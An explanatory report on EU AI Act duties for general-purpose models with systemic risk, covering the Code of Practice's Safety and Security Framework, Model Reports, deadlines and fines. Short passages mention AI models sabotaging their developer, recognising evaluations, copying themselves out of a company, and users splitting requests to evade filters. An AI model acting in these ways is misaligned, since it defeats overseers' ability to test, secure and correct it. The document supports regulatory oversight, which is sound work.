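# Confidential safety reports that AI developers send to the EU AI Office

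## The EU rules, the Code of Practice and the companies that signed it

Companies that build the most capable AI models have had safety duties under European Union law since August 2025. Most of them have promised to meet those duties partly by sending confidential documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. They made this promise by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. One of these documents, the Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), covers a whole company and describes how it assesses, accepts and reduces the gravest risks from its models. Another, the Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report), covers a single model and justifies releasing it.

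The duties come from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, sets requirements for high-risk uses and leaves most products alone. The Act has separate rules for models. In its published answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission describes a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it is a model. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that the Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models, so the documents go to one EU office without passing through a national regulator.

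### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products (*Recital 97*, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the AI Office uses a rule of thumb. According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, the Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

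The rules apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this means first making the model available in the Union by any route, including as a download, through a cloud service, through a programming interface or inside an application. Internal use also counts if the model serves a process essential to a product that the company sells to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. The rules apply wherever the company is based, so they also cover developers in California.

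The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. Each provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

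The Framework and the Model Report concern general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can fall into this category. It may have "high-impact capabilities", which Steptoe describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission may designate it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model.

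Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it while planning a training run, before there is a model to test, and providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model of this class. The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A company may contest it by showing from the model's actual capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its published answers list the model's autonomy and use of tools among the factors that may decide whether it does so. It can change the threshold through a delegated act as training methods and hardware improve.

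In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the category.

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for the providers of such models. They must:

- evaluate their models in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that the models may pose
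- track and report serious incidents
- protect the models with adequate cyber and physical security

Evaluation and assessment overlap. Evaluation means testing the model itself, while assessment covers everything else that affects the likelihood and severity of harm, including how people can access the model and what safeguards are in place. CSET criticizes the Act for requiring providers to "assess and mitigate" without saying what that means in practice. A company could comply in many ways, some of which would achieve almost nothing.

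### What the Code adds

The Code is meant to fill that gap. It has three chapters, each with its own authors. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the small number of companies with systemic-risk models.

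That chapter makes each of the four duties specific enough to check whether a company has met it. For evaluation, it names methods including benchmarks, red teaming (in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model's help. For assessment, it lists four risks that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks. Each provider decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must set the criteria in advance so that it cannot quietly relax them when a release date approaches.

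The chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents that vary with severity. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the example of a two-day deadline for an incident that affects critical infrastructure. Companies must keep security controls in place until they release the model publicly or decommission it.

Under the Code's transparency chapter, a company keeps its documentation on file and gives it to the AI Office on request. Signatories of the safety chapter send the AI Office their Frameworks and Model Reports without being asked, so it can read them before it suspects a problem.

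CSET judged the chapter considerably stricter than what companies were doing in mid-2025. It left open whether the chapter would have an effect beyond Europe, since that would depend on how the Code as a whole was received. CSET thought such an effect was more likely because training a model above the threshold costs so much that a developer is unlikely to build a second one for other markets. Any safety process the developer runs on its European model would then also apply to the model it sells elsewhere. CSET also noted that companies may decline to sign and devise their own methods, which would make a wider effect less likely.

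### What a signature secures

Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies less legal protection than some early accounts suggested. Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider that follows a code of practice "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance. Only a European harmonised standard, a formal technical norm, gives providers that follow it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators take adherence as proof of compliance, to the extent that the standard covers the duty. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code's signatories would enjoy this presumption, but the Digital Omnibus confirmed in July 2026 that they do not. Its recital 41 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The legislators gave this as their reason for dropping the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The Commission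 must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate and keep monitoring whether it works.

*EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, records that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025 as an adequate tool for showing compliance. The endorsement does not certify that a particular company has complied, so the Commission may weigh a company's adherence to the Code as evidence and, in principle, find it insufficient.

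Signing still has considerable practical benefits. In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the European Commission committed to focusing its enforcement, for companies that adhere to the Code, on monitoring that adherence. It also promised that signatories that had not carried out every measure immediately after signing would not necessarily have broken their commitments, and that the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith. The Commission justified this by the Code's newness and gave the security measures as an example of work that takes time. That justification weakens as the Code ages, although the Commission set no end date for this leniency.

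Companies can also opt out of individual chapters of the Code, but they then lose its help in demonstrating compliance on those subjects. They may withdraw their signatures at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, signatories decide whether to sign the new version. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories meet so that they apply the Code consistently.

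### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market from that day on. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All four of CSET's examples are older models, so their developers could lawfully leave them out of the new regime for two years, and may have retired them by then. These dates did not change when the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, although some readers took that for a general delay.

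The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers over providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists them. The Commission may request information, which under Article 91 is a formal demand backed by fines, and may request access to a model to evaluate it. It may require a provider to reduce risks, request that the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and impose fines.

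The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which carries the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same figures. Some press reports have put the maximum at 7% of turnover, which is wrong for these providers. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million; for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million.

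The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to comply with a request for documents or information, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. When setting the amount, it takes into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

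The first half of the second of these grounds concerns formal requests under Article 91. The wording does not make clear whether the second half, on misleading information, also covers a Model Report that a company submitted voluntarily under the Code. If it does not, the Commission would have to treat a misleading Model Report as an infringement of the Act itself, or repeat its questions in a formal request and act on the answer.

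So far the Commission presents fines as a last resort. Since 2025 its staff have held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice". It expected to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers if the dialogues were not enough.

### Who signed

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission's page on the Code listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other thirteen are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, LINAGORA, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The page listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separately because it has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI has therefore promised to write the same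 Framework and Model Reports as the others, but it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations.

The list does not show which of the 21 took on the safety chapter. That chapter is the main reason for a company with a systemic-risk model to sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clearly have such models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI very probably do too. Many of the others are small firms or makers of specialised models. A provider that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may still sign the chapter, but it must then specify which of its models the measures will cover, and the page does not show which companies have done so. The number of companies that must send the AI Office a Framework is therefore likely to be well under 22. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

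Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and neither it nor the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are on the list of signatories. Article 55 applies to any company that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed. Non-signatories have no agreed way to show that they comply, and the Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It has also warned them that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

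## What the Framework and the Model Report must contain

The Safety and Security chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments, most of them with numbered measures. Measure 1.1 lists what a company must put in its Framework, and Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list what it must put in a Model Report. The lists specify the topics to cover but are much less specific about how much detail to give. They often ask only for a "high level" description or an "appropriate" action, and each company must initially judge what those terms require.

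*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025) illustrates what an imaginary developer might send. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dated the draft 13 August and revised it on 18 November. In both versions, METR warned that the text might not fully adhere to the Code. In November it added that it did not consider the draft state of the art, or enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which the Code's glossary defines as one that goes beyond best practice, so a company that copied METR's text would fall short by METR's own account.

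### The Framework

Measure 1.1 first requires the company to describe, at a high level, its existing and planned processes and measures for assessing and reducing systemic risk. In its November version, METR marked each passage with the rule behind it. It interpreted this requirement as covering Commitments 2 to 6 of the chapter, which concern how the company identifies and analyses risks, decides whether to accept them, and makes its models safe and secure. The rest of the measure requires specific items.

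The company must describe and justify its trigger points, which determine when it runs lighter tests on a model between full assessments. These tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. METR's imaginary developer runs them whenever effective compute doubles, after each round of post-training, and before it gives new teams access to the model, gives the model new tools, or uses it for significant internal work. METR left the justification blank. A company might justify testing at each doubling by showing that doubling compute has never raised its models' scores on hacking tests by more than a few points, so a dangerous jump between two tests is unlikely.

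For each systemic risk, the company must also define levels of danger, or "systemic risk tiers", and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 a tier must be measurable and must refer to what the model can do, although the company may add other measures, such as estimates of harm. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. Where tiers do not suit a risk the company may use other criteria, but not for the four risks that every provider must consider. METR's two versions give an idea of what the definitions look like:

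| Risk | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Same tier, plus a second at 40 hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model matches three named models on biological tests | Same tier |
| Loss of control: automated AI research | The model completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | The eight hours become 40 |
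| Loss of control: sabotage inside the company | A list of unacceptable outcomes, with no measurement | Same list, plus indicators, such as 80% success on software tasks longer than eight hours |
| Harmful manipulation | Blank | Blank |

The cyber tier is specific enough for testers to check. The tier for chemical and biological weapons is defined by comparison with existing models. METR presumes that a model could help non-experts cause mass casualties if it performs about as well on biological tests as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent or Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Those three companies had already taken precautions in case their models had this ability, so they had arguably reached the tier before METR published it. METR points out that a company in that position must define a higher tier, and suggests one for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading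 state weapons programme.

A real signatory could not leave the entries for harmful manipulation blank, because it must define a measurable tier for that risk too. METR also cautions that there is no clear link between benchmark scores and the capacity for real-world harm, so a measurable tier can still measure the wrong thing.

The company must also explain how it judges each risk, and all of them together, and why its method keeps them acceptable, since tiers alone do not determine how much risk is too much. The Code sets no maximum level of risk. Among possible approaches to overall risk, METR lists a published proposal to tolerate no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Many people would find that figure alarmingly high, but a company that adopted it would still have stated a criterion, and the AI Office would have to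 argue that the criterion was not "appropriate".

For each tier, the company must outline the safety and security measures it would need once a model reached that tier. Before METR's developer builds a model at the eight-hour cyber tier, it secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by most malicious attackers, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls SL3. Before release, it checks the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities and sends such requests from everyone else to a weaker model. It also monitors use and trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

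At the 40-hour tier, METR adds background checks for users, usage limits and direct contact with national cybersecurity authorities. It also raises the security standard to SL4, which is meant to stop sophisticated state-level attackers. In August, METR had said that measures at SL4 and above existed only in outline. A company that adopted the November tier word for word could not begin developing a model at that tier until someone had worked out the SL4 measures in detail.

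For each risk with tiers, the Framework must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts produced with other developers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR provides a blank form for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A developer might write that it sees a 10% chance of passing its cyber tier within four months, 50% within ten months and 90% within two years, provided that its training compute keeps growing at the present rate. METR says the forecasts are meant to ensure that safeguards are ready in time.

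The company must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model, and if so, by what process. This excludes independent evaluators, whose influence the company describes in the Model Report. For example, if a national cybersecurity agency could persuade the company to postpone a release, the company must explain how the agency's view reaches the people who decide.

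The Framework must describe who is responsible for what. Measure 8.1 names four roles, and the Code presumes that a company has met the measure if it assigns them along these lines:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
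- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Separating the chief risk officer from research and products is the most demanding part, because the people who check a model can't be the ones whose launch the check might delay. The company must also explain how it updates the Framework and how it determines that an update has the approvals it needs.

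### The Model Report

In a Model Report, the company explains how it has applied its Framework to a particular model. The company may cover several models in one report if it cannot explain how it handled one without the others, and it may refer to information it has already sent to the AI Office.

#### Description and specification

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes at a high level the model's architecture, training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models on the market. It also describes the model's capabilities, "propensities" (tendencies, such as inventing facts or resisting correction) and "affordances" (things the model's situation makes possible, such as access to tools or extra computing power). The company must list the versions it will release or use and state how their risks and safeguards differ.

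The developer must also describe how people have used the model and how it expects them to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. For example, a company must disclose that it has a model write code for its successor or grade the successor's safety tests.

The company must also specify how it intends the model to behave. The specification sets out the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). For instance, a company might write that its own rules override a user's request and that the model should refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A regulator can then tell whether a behaviour is a fault or a design choice.

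#### The justification for accepting the risk

Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. Suppose a company uses METR's eight-hour cyber tier, which a model reaches at a success rate of 50%, and its new model succeeds 30% of the time. The company has to show that the gap of 20 percentage points is large enough to allow for improvements to the model after the test, abilities the testers missed, and users getting round the safeguards. Measure 4.1 lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration. A 20-point gap might be defensible if the company's earlier tests had underestimated its models by up to 10 points, but not if they had been wrong by 25.

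The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In this example, they might include a new tool that pushes the success rate above 50%, or a decision to let customers retrain the model. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. Because the company chooses the conditions itself, a short or vague list will trigger fewer updates. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed, and whether external evaluators or other outsiders informed the decision.

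#### Evidence about the risks

The documentation under Measure 7.3 is the longest part. The company explains how it identified risks, how it assumed customers would build the model into products, and what its risk modelling showed. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The Code accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a numerical range for probability and for damage in euros. Two companies can therefore meet the requirement with estimates that the AI Office cannot compare.

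For each estimate, developers must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. A wide gap means the model's safety depends heavily on the safeguards working.

The company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, which tasks the test involved, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans and other versions of the model. A poorly run test can make a model look safer than it is. Under Appendix 3 of the Code, testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model.

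The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a biology test, a sample might be a question about a laboratory procedure and the model's full answer. For a hacking test, it might be the whole sequence of commands the model tried. Random selection prevents the company from picking only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested in 2% of its runs, the chance that a sample of five includes such a run is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 100 samples, the chance rises to about 87%.

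The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to add any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random sample. But the AI Office would need some reason to ask, and the company decides which runs are important enough to add.

#### Resources for testers

The company must describe the access and other resources it gave to its own testers and to external ones. Appendix 3 provides standards for judging whether these were adequate. Under it, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and test methods, and testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

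A company can arrange for external evaluators to tell the AI Office directly whether they had enough time and access, instead of describing this itself. The evaluators send this information at the same time as the company supplies its Model Report. The option covers the conditions of their work but not their findings, and the company decides whether to use it.

#### Safeguards, security and future plans

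The company must describe all its safety mitigations, explain why they are robust enough, including against people who try to defeat them, and state their limitations. One limitation the Code mentions is that training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents might miss a request that a user splits into several harmless-looking parts.

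The company states its "Security Goal", meaning the attackers it intends to withstand, and how its measures achieve it. The goal must cover insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company, and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the company replaces a measure on the Code's list, such as encrypting stored weights, it must justify the substitute. A model less capable than at least one freely downloadable model is exempt from the security commitment, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

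The company must also describe, at a high level, its plans for the next six months, including the techniques and resources it intends to use to develop the model further, how later models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans. For example, it might report that it will use the current model to generate training problems for the next one, and that it expects the next one to work unsupervised for longer. The Code treats these plans as subject to change.

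#### External reports and changes in the field

Under Measure 7.4, the company must include any available reports from external evaluators and outside security reviewers. It must let evaluators control the publication of their findings and respect existing confidentiality obligations, so a critical report might be left out if an earlier agreement keeps it confidential. The company must also explain why it chose its evaluators, who must have significant expertise in the risk and no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

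If the company used no external evaluator, it must give one of two justifications that the Code accepts. The first is that the model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test. The second is that the company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the candidates it found, but still could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must count the lack of external evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

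Finally, under Measure 7.5, the company must tell the AI Office whether its work materially alters the risk landscape beyond the model itself. The Code's examples include a newly found relationship between training resources and performance that suggests new ways to improve models, a much more efficient architecture, reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model produces before answering) that humans find harder to read, and a technique that makes it easier to train a model across scattered computers. The last example could matter to a regulator because large training runs are easier to notice when they happen in one place.

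### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Companies often release models that are no more capable than ones they already sell, such as a smaller and cheaper version of a flagship. Appendix 2 relaxes some duties for these. The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- The model either reached the market before 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the chapter, or has gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
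- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for models the company developed itself.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way the harm could occur, the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. Small increases in capability do not disqualify the model if they leave the risk materially unchanged. The company must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

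The test applies to one risk at a time. A small model tuned for programming might qualify for chemical weapons but not for cyber offence, so the company would still need outside testing of its hacking abilities. A model that qualifies for a risk needs no external evaluators for it, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates of the report. Qualifying models don't need a published summary either. The company must still write a Model Report and justify in it how both models meet the criteria. METR's imaginary developer also allows itself simpler reporting for such models, although the appendix does not expressly permit this.

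The date in the first condition is generous because it lets a company compare a new model with an old one that nobody assessed under the Code, as long as the company knows of no reason to think the old one unsafe. This should matter less over time for flagship models, since a company that sets out to build a more capable model will soon exceed its mid-2025 scores, but the date will continue to help smaller models.

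A company that released a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, could in theory end up with one far stronger than any it had assessed. The appendix appears to prevent this, because a newer model can serve as a reference only if it has gone through the full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

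### Small companies and records kept on request

The Code sets lighter duties for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up. These companies may include less detail in a Model Report, as far as their size and capacity require, so a developer with 60 staff might describe its test set-up in two pages where a large company would write twenty. They may ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, and one board member can take on the oversight that a large company would normally give to a committee. Measure 1.1 has no similar exception, so a small signatory's Framework must include the same items as a large one's.

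All signatories must also keep further records, which they hand over only when the AI Office asks. Measure 10.1 covers detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, and, as far as the company knows, of how the model fits into AI systems. An introductory note to the Code's transparency chapter explains that this measure covers the documentation that Section 2 of the AI Act's Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk. The note appears in *Code of Practice*, the unofficial web edition by Zacherl (2025), one of the safety chapter's vice-chairs.

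A company's records differ from its Model Report largely in depth. In the report, the company might write that its model is a transformer that activates only some of its parts for each word, while in its records it would give the number and size of those parts. It must keep the records for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. It must also keep track of its key decisions on risk and its reasons for choosing one method over another, although it doesn't have to gather that material in one place until asked.

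### Which items explain risk and which could be misused

The same document contains information that would help a reader judge a model and information that would help someone steal, misuse or copy it. Companies that publish summaries may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code does not classify each item, so the entries below are judgements.

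| Item | What it explains about risk | Use to an attacker or competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and acceptance criteria | How much danger the company will accept | Little |
| Allocation of responsibility | Who can stop a release | Little |
| Justification, margins and conditions for failure | Why the company thinks the model is safe, and what would change its mind | Some: an attacker learns which changes would defeat the safeguards |
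| Forecasts and six-month plans | How soon greater risks may arrive | High for a competitor |
| Architecture, training method and data | Little without test results | High for a competitor |
| Model specification and system prompt | How the model should behave | Some: the wording may help users get round it |
| Evaluation scores and methods | What the model can do, and how well the company checked | Some, mainly for tests involving weapons |
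| Sample inputs and outputs | Whether the scores mean what the company claims | High for an attacker where they contain working attacks or weapons advice |
| Safety mitigations and their limitations | What stands between a dangerous ability and its use | High for an attacker |
| Security Goal and security measures | Which thieves the company expects to stop | The goal, little; the detailed measures, high for an attacker |
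| External evaluators' reports | Whether outsiders agree | Depends on the technical detail |
| External security reviews | Whether the defences work | High for an attacker while weaknesses remain |
| Changes in the risk landscape | Where the whole field may be heading | High for a competitor |

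## When the documents are sent, updated and delayed

The Code counts its deadlines from two events. One is the notification in which a provider tells the Commission that it has, or will have, a model above the compute threshold. The other is "placing on the market", which for most models means their public release in the EU. An invented company that notifies the Commission on Monday 4 January 2027 and releases its model on Monday 1 March would face these dates:

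| Latest date | What the company must do | How the date arises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Confirm its Framework | Four weeks after notification; the other limit, two weeks before release, falls later, on 15 February |
| 8 February | Give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim one | Day of release |
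| 22 March | Give the AI Office the full report, if it sent an interim one | 15 business days after release |
| 1 September | Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Six months after release |
| 1 March 2028 | Assess whether the Framework is still adequate | 12 months after release |

### Before release

Article 52 of the Act requires notification, so the duty also applies to companies that have not signed the Code. A provider must notify within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts and notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explain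 how the provider arrived at it, but it need not describe the model's capabilities.

A signatory that contests the classification in its notification should still have its Framework ready within four weeks, because contesting it does not suspend a provider's duties.

The two-week limit matters only to a company that notifies the Commission less than six weeks before release. That should be rare if companies notify before training, as the Commission expects, because training and testing a large model usually takes months. A company that notifies that early must finish its first Framework under the four-week limit, long before it has a model to sell. A company that confirmed a Framework for an earlier model has presumably met both limits already, but it must keep the text up to date.

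Companies must send the AI Office the Framework without redactions. Even if a company confirms the Framework exactly two weeks before releasing a model, the Office has it for about a week before the release.

The Model Report can come later. Under Measure 7.7 of the AI Office's Code, the company must provide it "by the time" it places the model on the market, through a public link or a secure channel that the Office specifies. The company may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to the company require it. Measure 1.4 makes no such exception for Frameworks. According to the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must submit the report "prior to release", but the Code lets them submit it on the day they place the model on the market and, in some cases, later.

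### The delay of up to 15 business days

A company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late to make it easier to place a model on the market. This is allowed only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay.

The interim report contains only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which cover the justification for accepting the risks and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The company can leave the test results, sample outputs, description of safeguards and external evaluators' reports for the full report. For three weeks, the Office might therefore know that the company considers a margin of 20 percentage points on hacking tests sufficient, but not have the test results.

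The delay applies only to delivering the report and gives no extra time for the safety work. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment before release, and in Commitment 7 signatories promise to create the Model Report before placing the model on the market. The Office would find it hard to tell whether a company had done this, because a company still running biology tests on 10 March could send the same interim report as one that was only correcting the wording of a finished text. The Office might discover the difference later if it asked for the underlying records and checked their dates.

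The Code does not explain how the Office decides whether a company is acting in good faith, whether the company must ask before using the delay, or what happens if the Office objects once the model is public. The Commission has not said whether its promise to presume good faith while signatories put the Code into practice also satisfies the good-faith condition for the delay. The Code also does not limit how often a company may use the delay. A company that used it for every release would comply with the wording, although the Office might reasonably begin to doubt its good faith.

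### When a report must be updated

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Measure 7.6 gives examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company itself listed as defeating its justification has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per answer.
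- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better tests, or doubts about the old ones, suggest that the risk assessment was materially wrong.

The fourth example also covers other companies' models. The Code's glossary defines a "similar model" as one that the signatory assumes, based on what it knows, to have materially similar abilities, tendencies and affordances. If a rival's similar model nearly caused a power cut, the invented company might have to revise its own report even though its own model had caused no such incident.

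The company should complete an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for it. But if the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish both the full risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed version on the market.

This rule covers many releases that customers would regard as new models. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever further training it adds. If the invented company released a version with more training in programming on 7 June 2027, it would have to send the Office an updated report instead of a new one. It would have to finish the update before release, but it could deliver the text up to five business days after confirming it. If it confirmed the update on release day, it could deliver it as late as 14 June. The 15-day delay also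 applies to updates. If that delay starts when the five days end, the Office might not have the full text until 5 July, four weeks after release.

Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. Each update must rest on another full risk assessment, although the company may reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. Measure 7.6 does not specify whether the six months run from the release or from the last delivery. If the invented company delivered its full report on 22 March, it could argue that the update was due on 22 September instead of 1 September.

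A company can skip the six-monthly update in three cases. The first is when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since its last report, which is unlikely for a flagship model that the company keeps improving or connecting to new tools. The second is when the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. The invented company could skip its 1 September update if it planned to release a successor on 20 September, but the Code does not say when the update would be due if the release were delayed until December. The third is when the model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test for every identified risk.

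Each update of a Model Report or Framework must include a changelog that explains what the company changed and why, with a version number and date.

The company must assess the Framework itself every 12 months from the release of the model, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company is failing to follow it. It considers whether the Framework suits its models now and will suit them over the next 12 months. It also records each time it departed from the Framework, with the reasons, and makes a plan to correct any problem that could recur.

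If the assessment shows that the Framework needs changing, the company must update it without undue delay and send the new version to the AI Office. Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates, not the assessment. A company could therefore find that it had skipped a required test, record this internally and send the Office nothing, unless the Office asked or another duty, such as incident reporting, applied.

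### No approval before release

These Measures do not require the AI Office to approve a model before release or to reply to a Model Report. Under Measure 4.2, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Office may disagree with the company's judgement, but the model may already be public by then.

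On the morning of 1 March, the Office might have only the invented company's Framework and its compute estimate. The Office can ask for more at any time, and the company may volunteer a draft, but the timetable does not depend on either. The Office's strongest powers, such as requesting a withdrawal, are of limited use once the company has released a model for download, because people will still have copies of the weights. The Code allows the 15-day delay for these models too.

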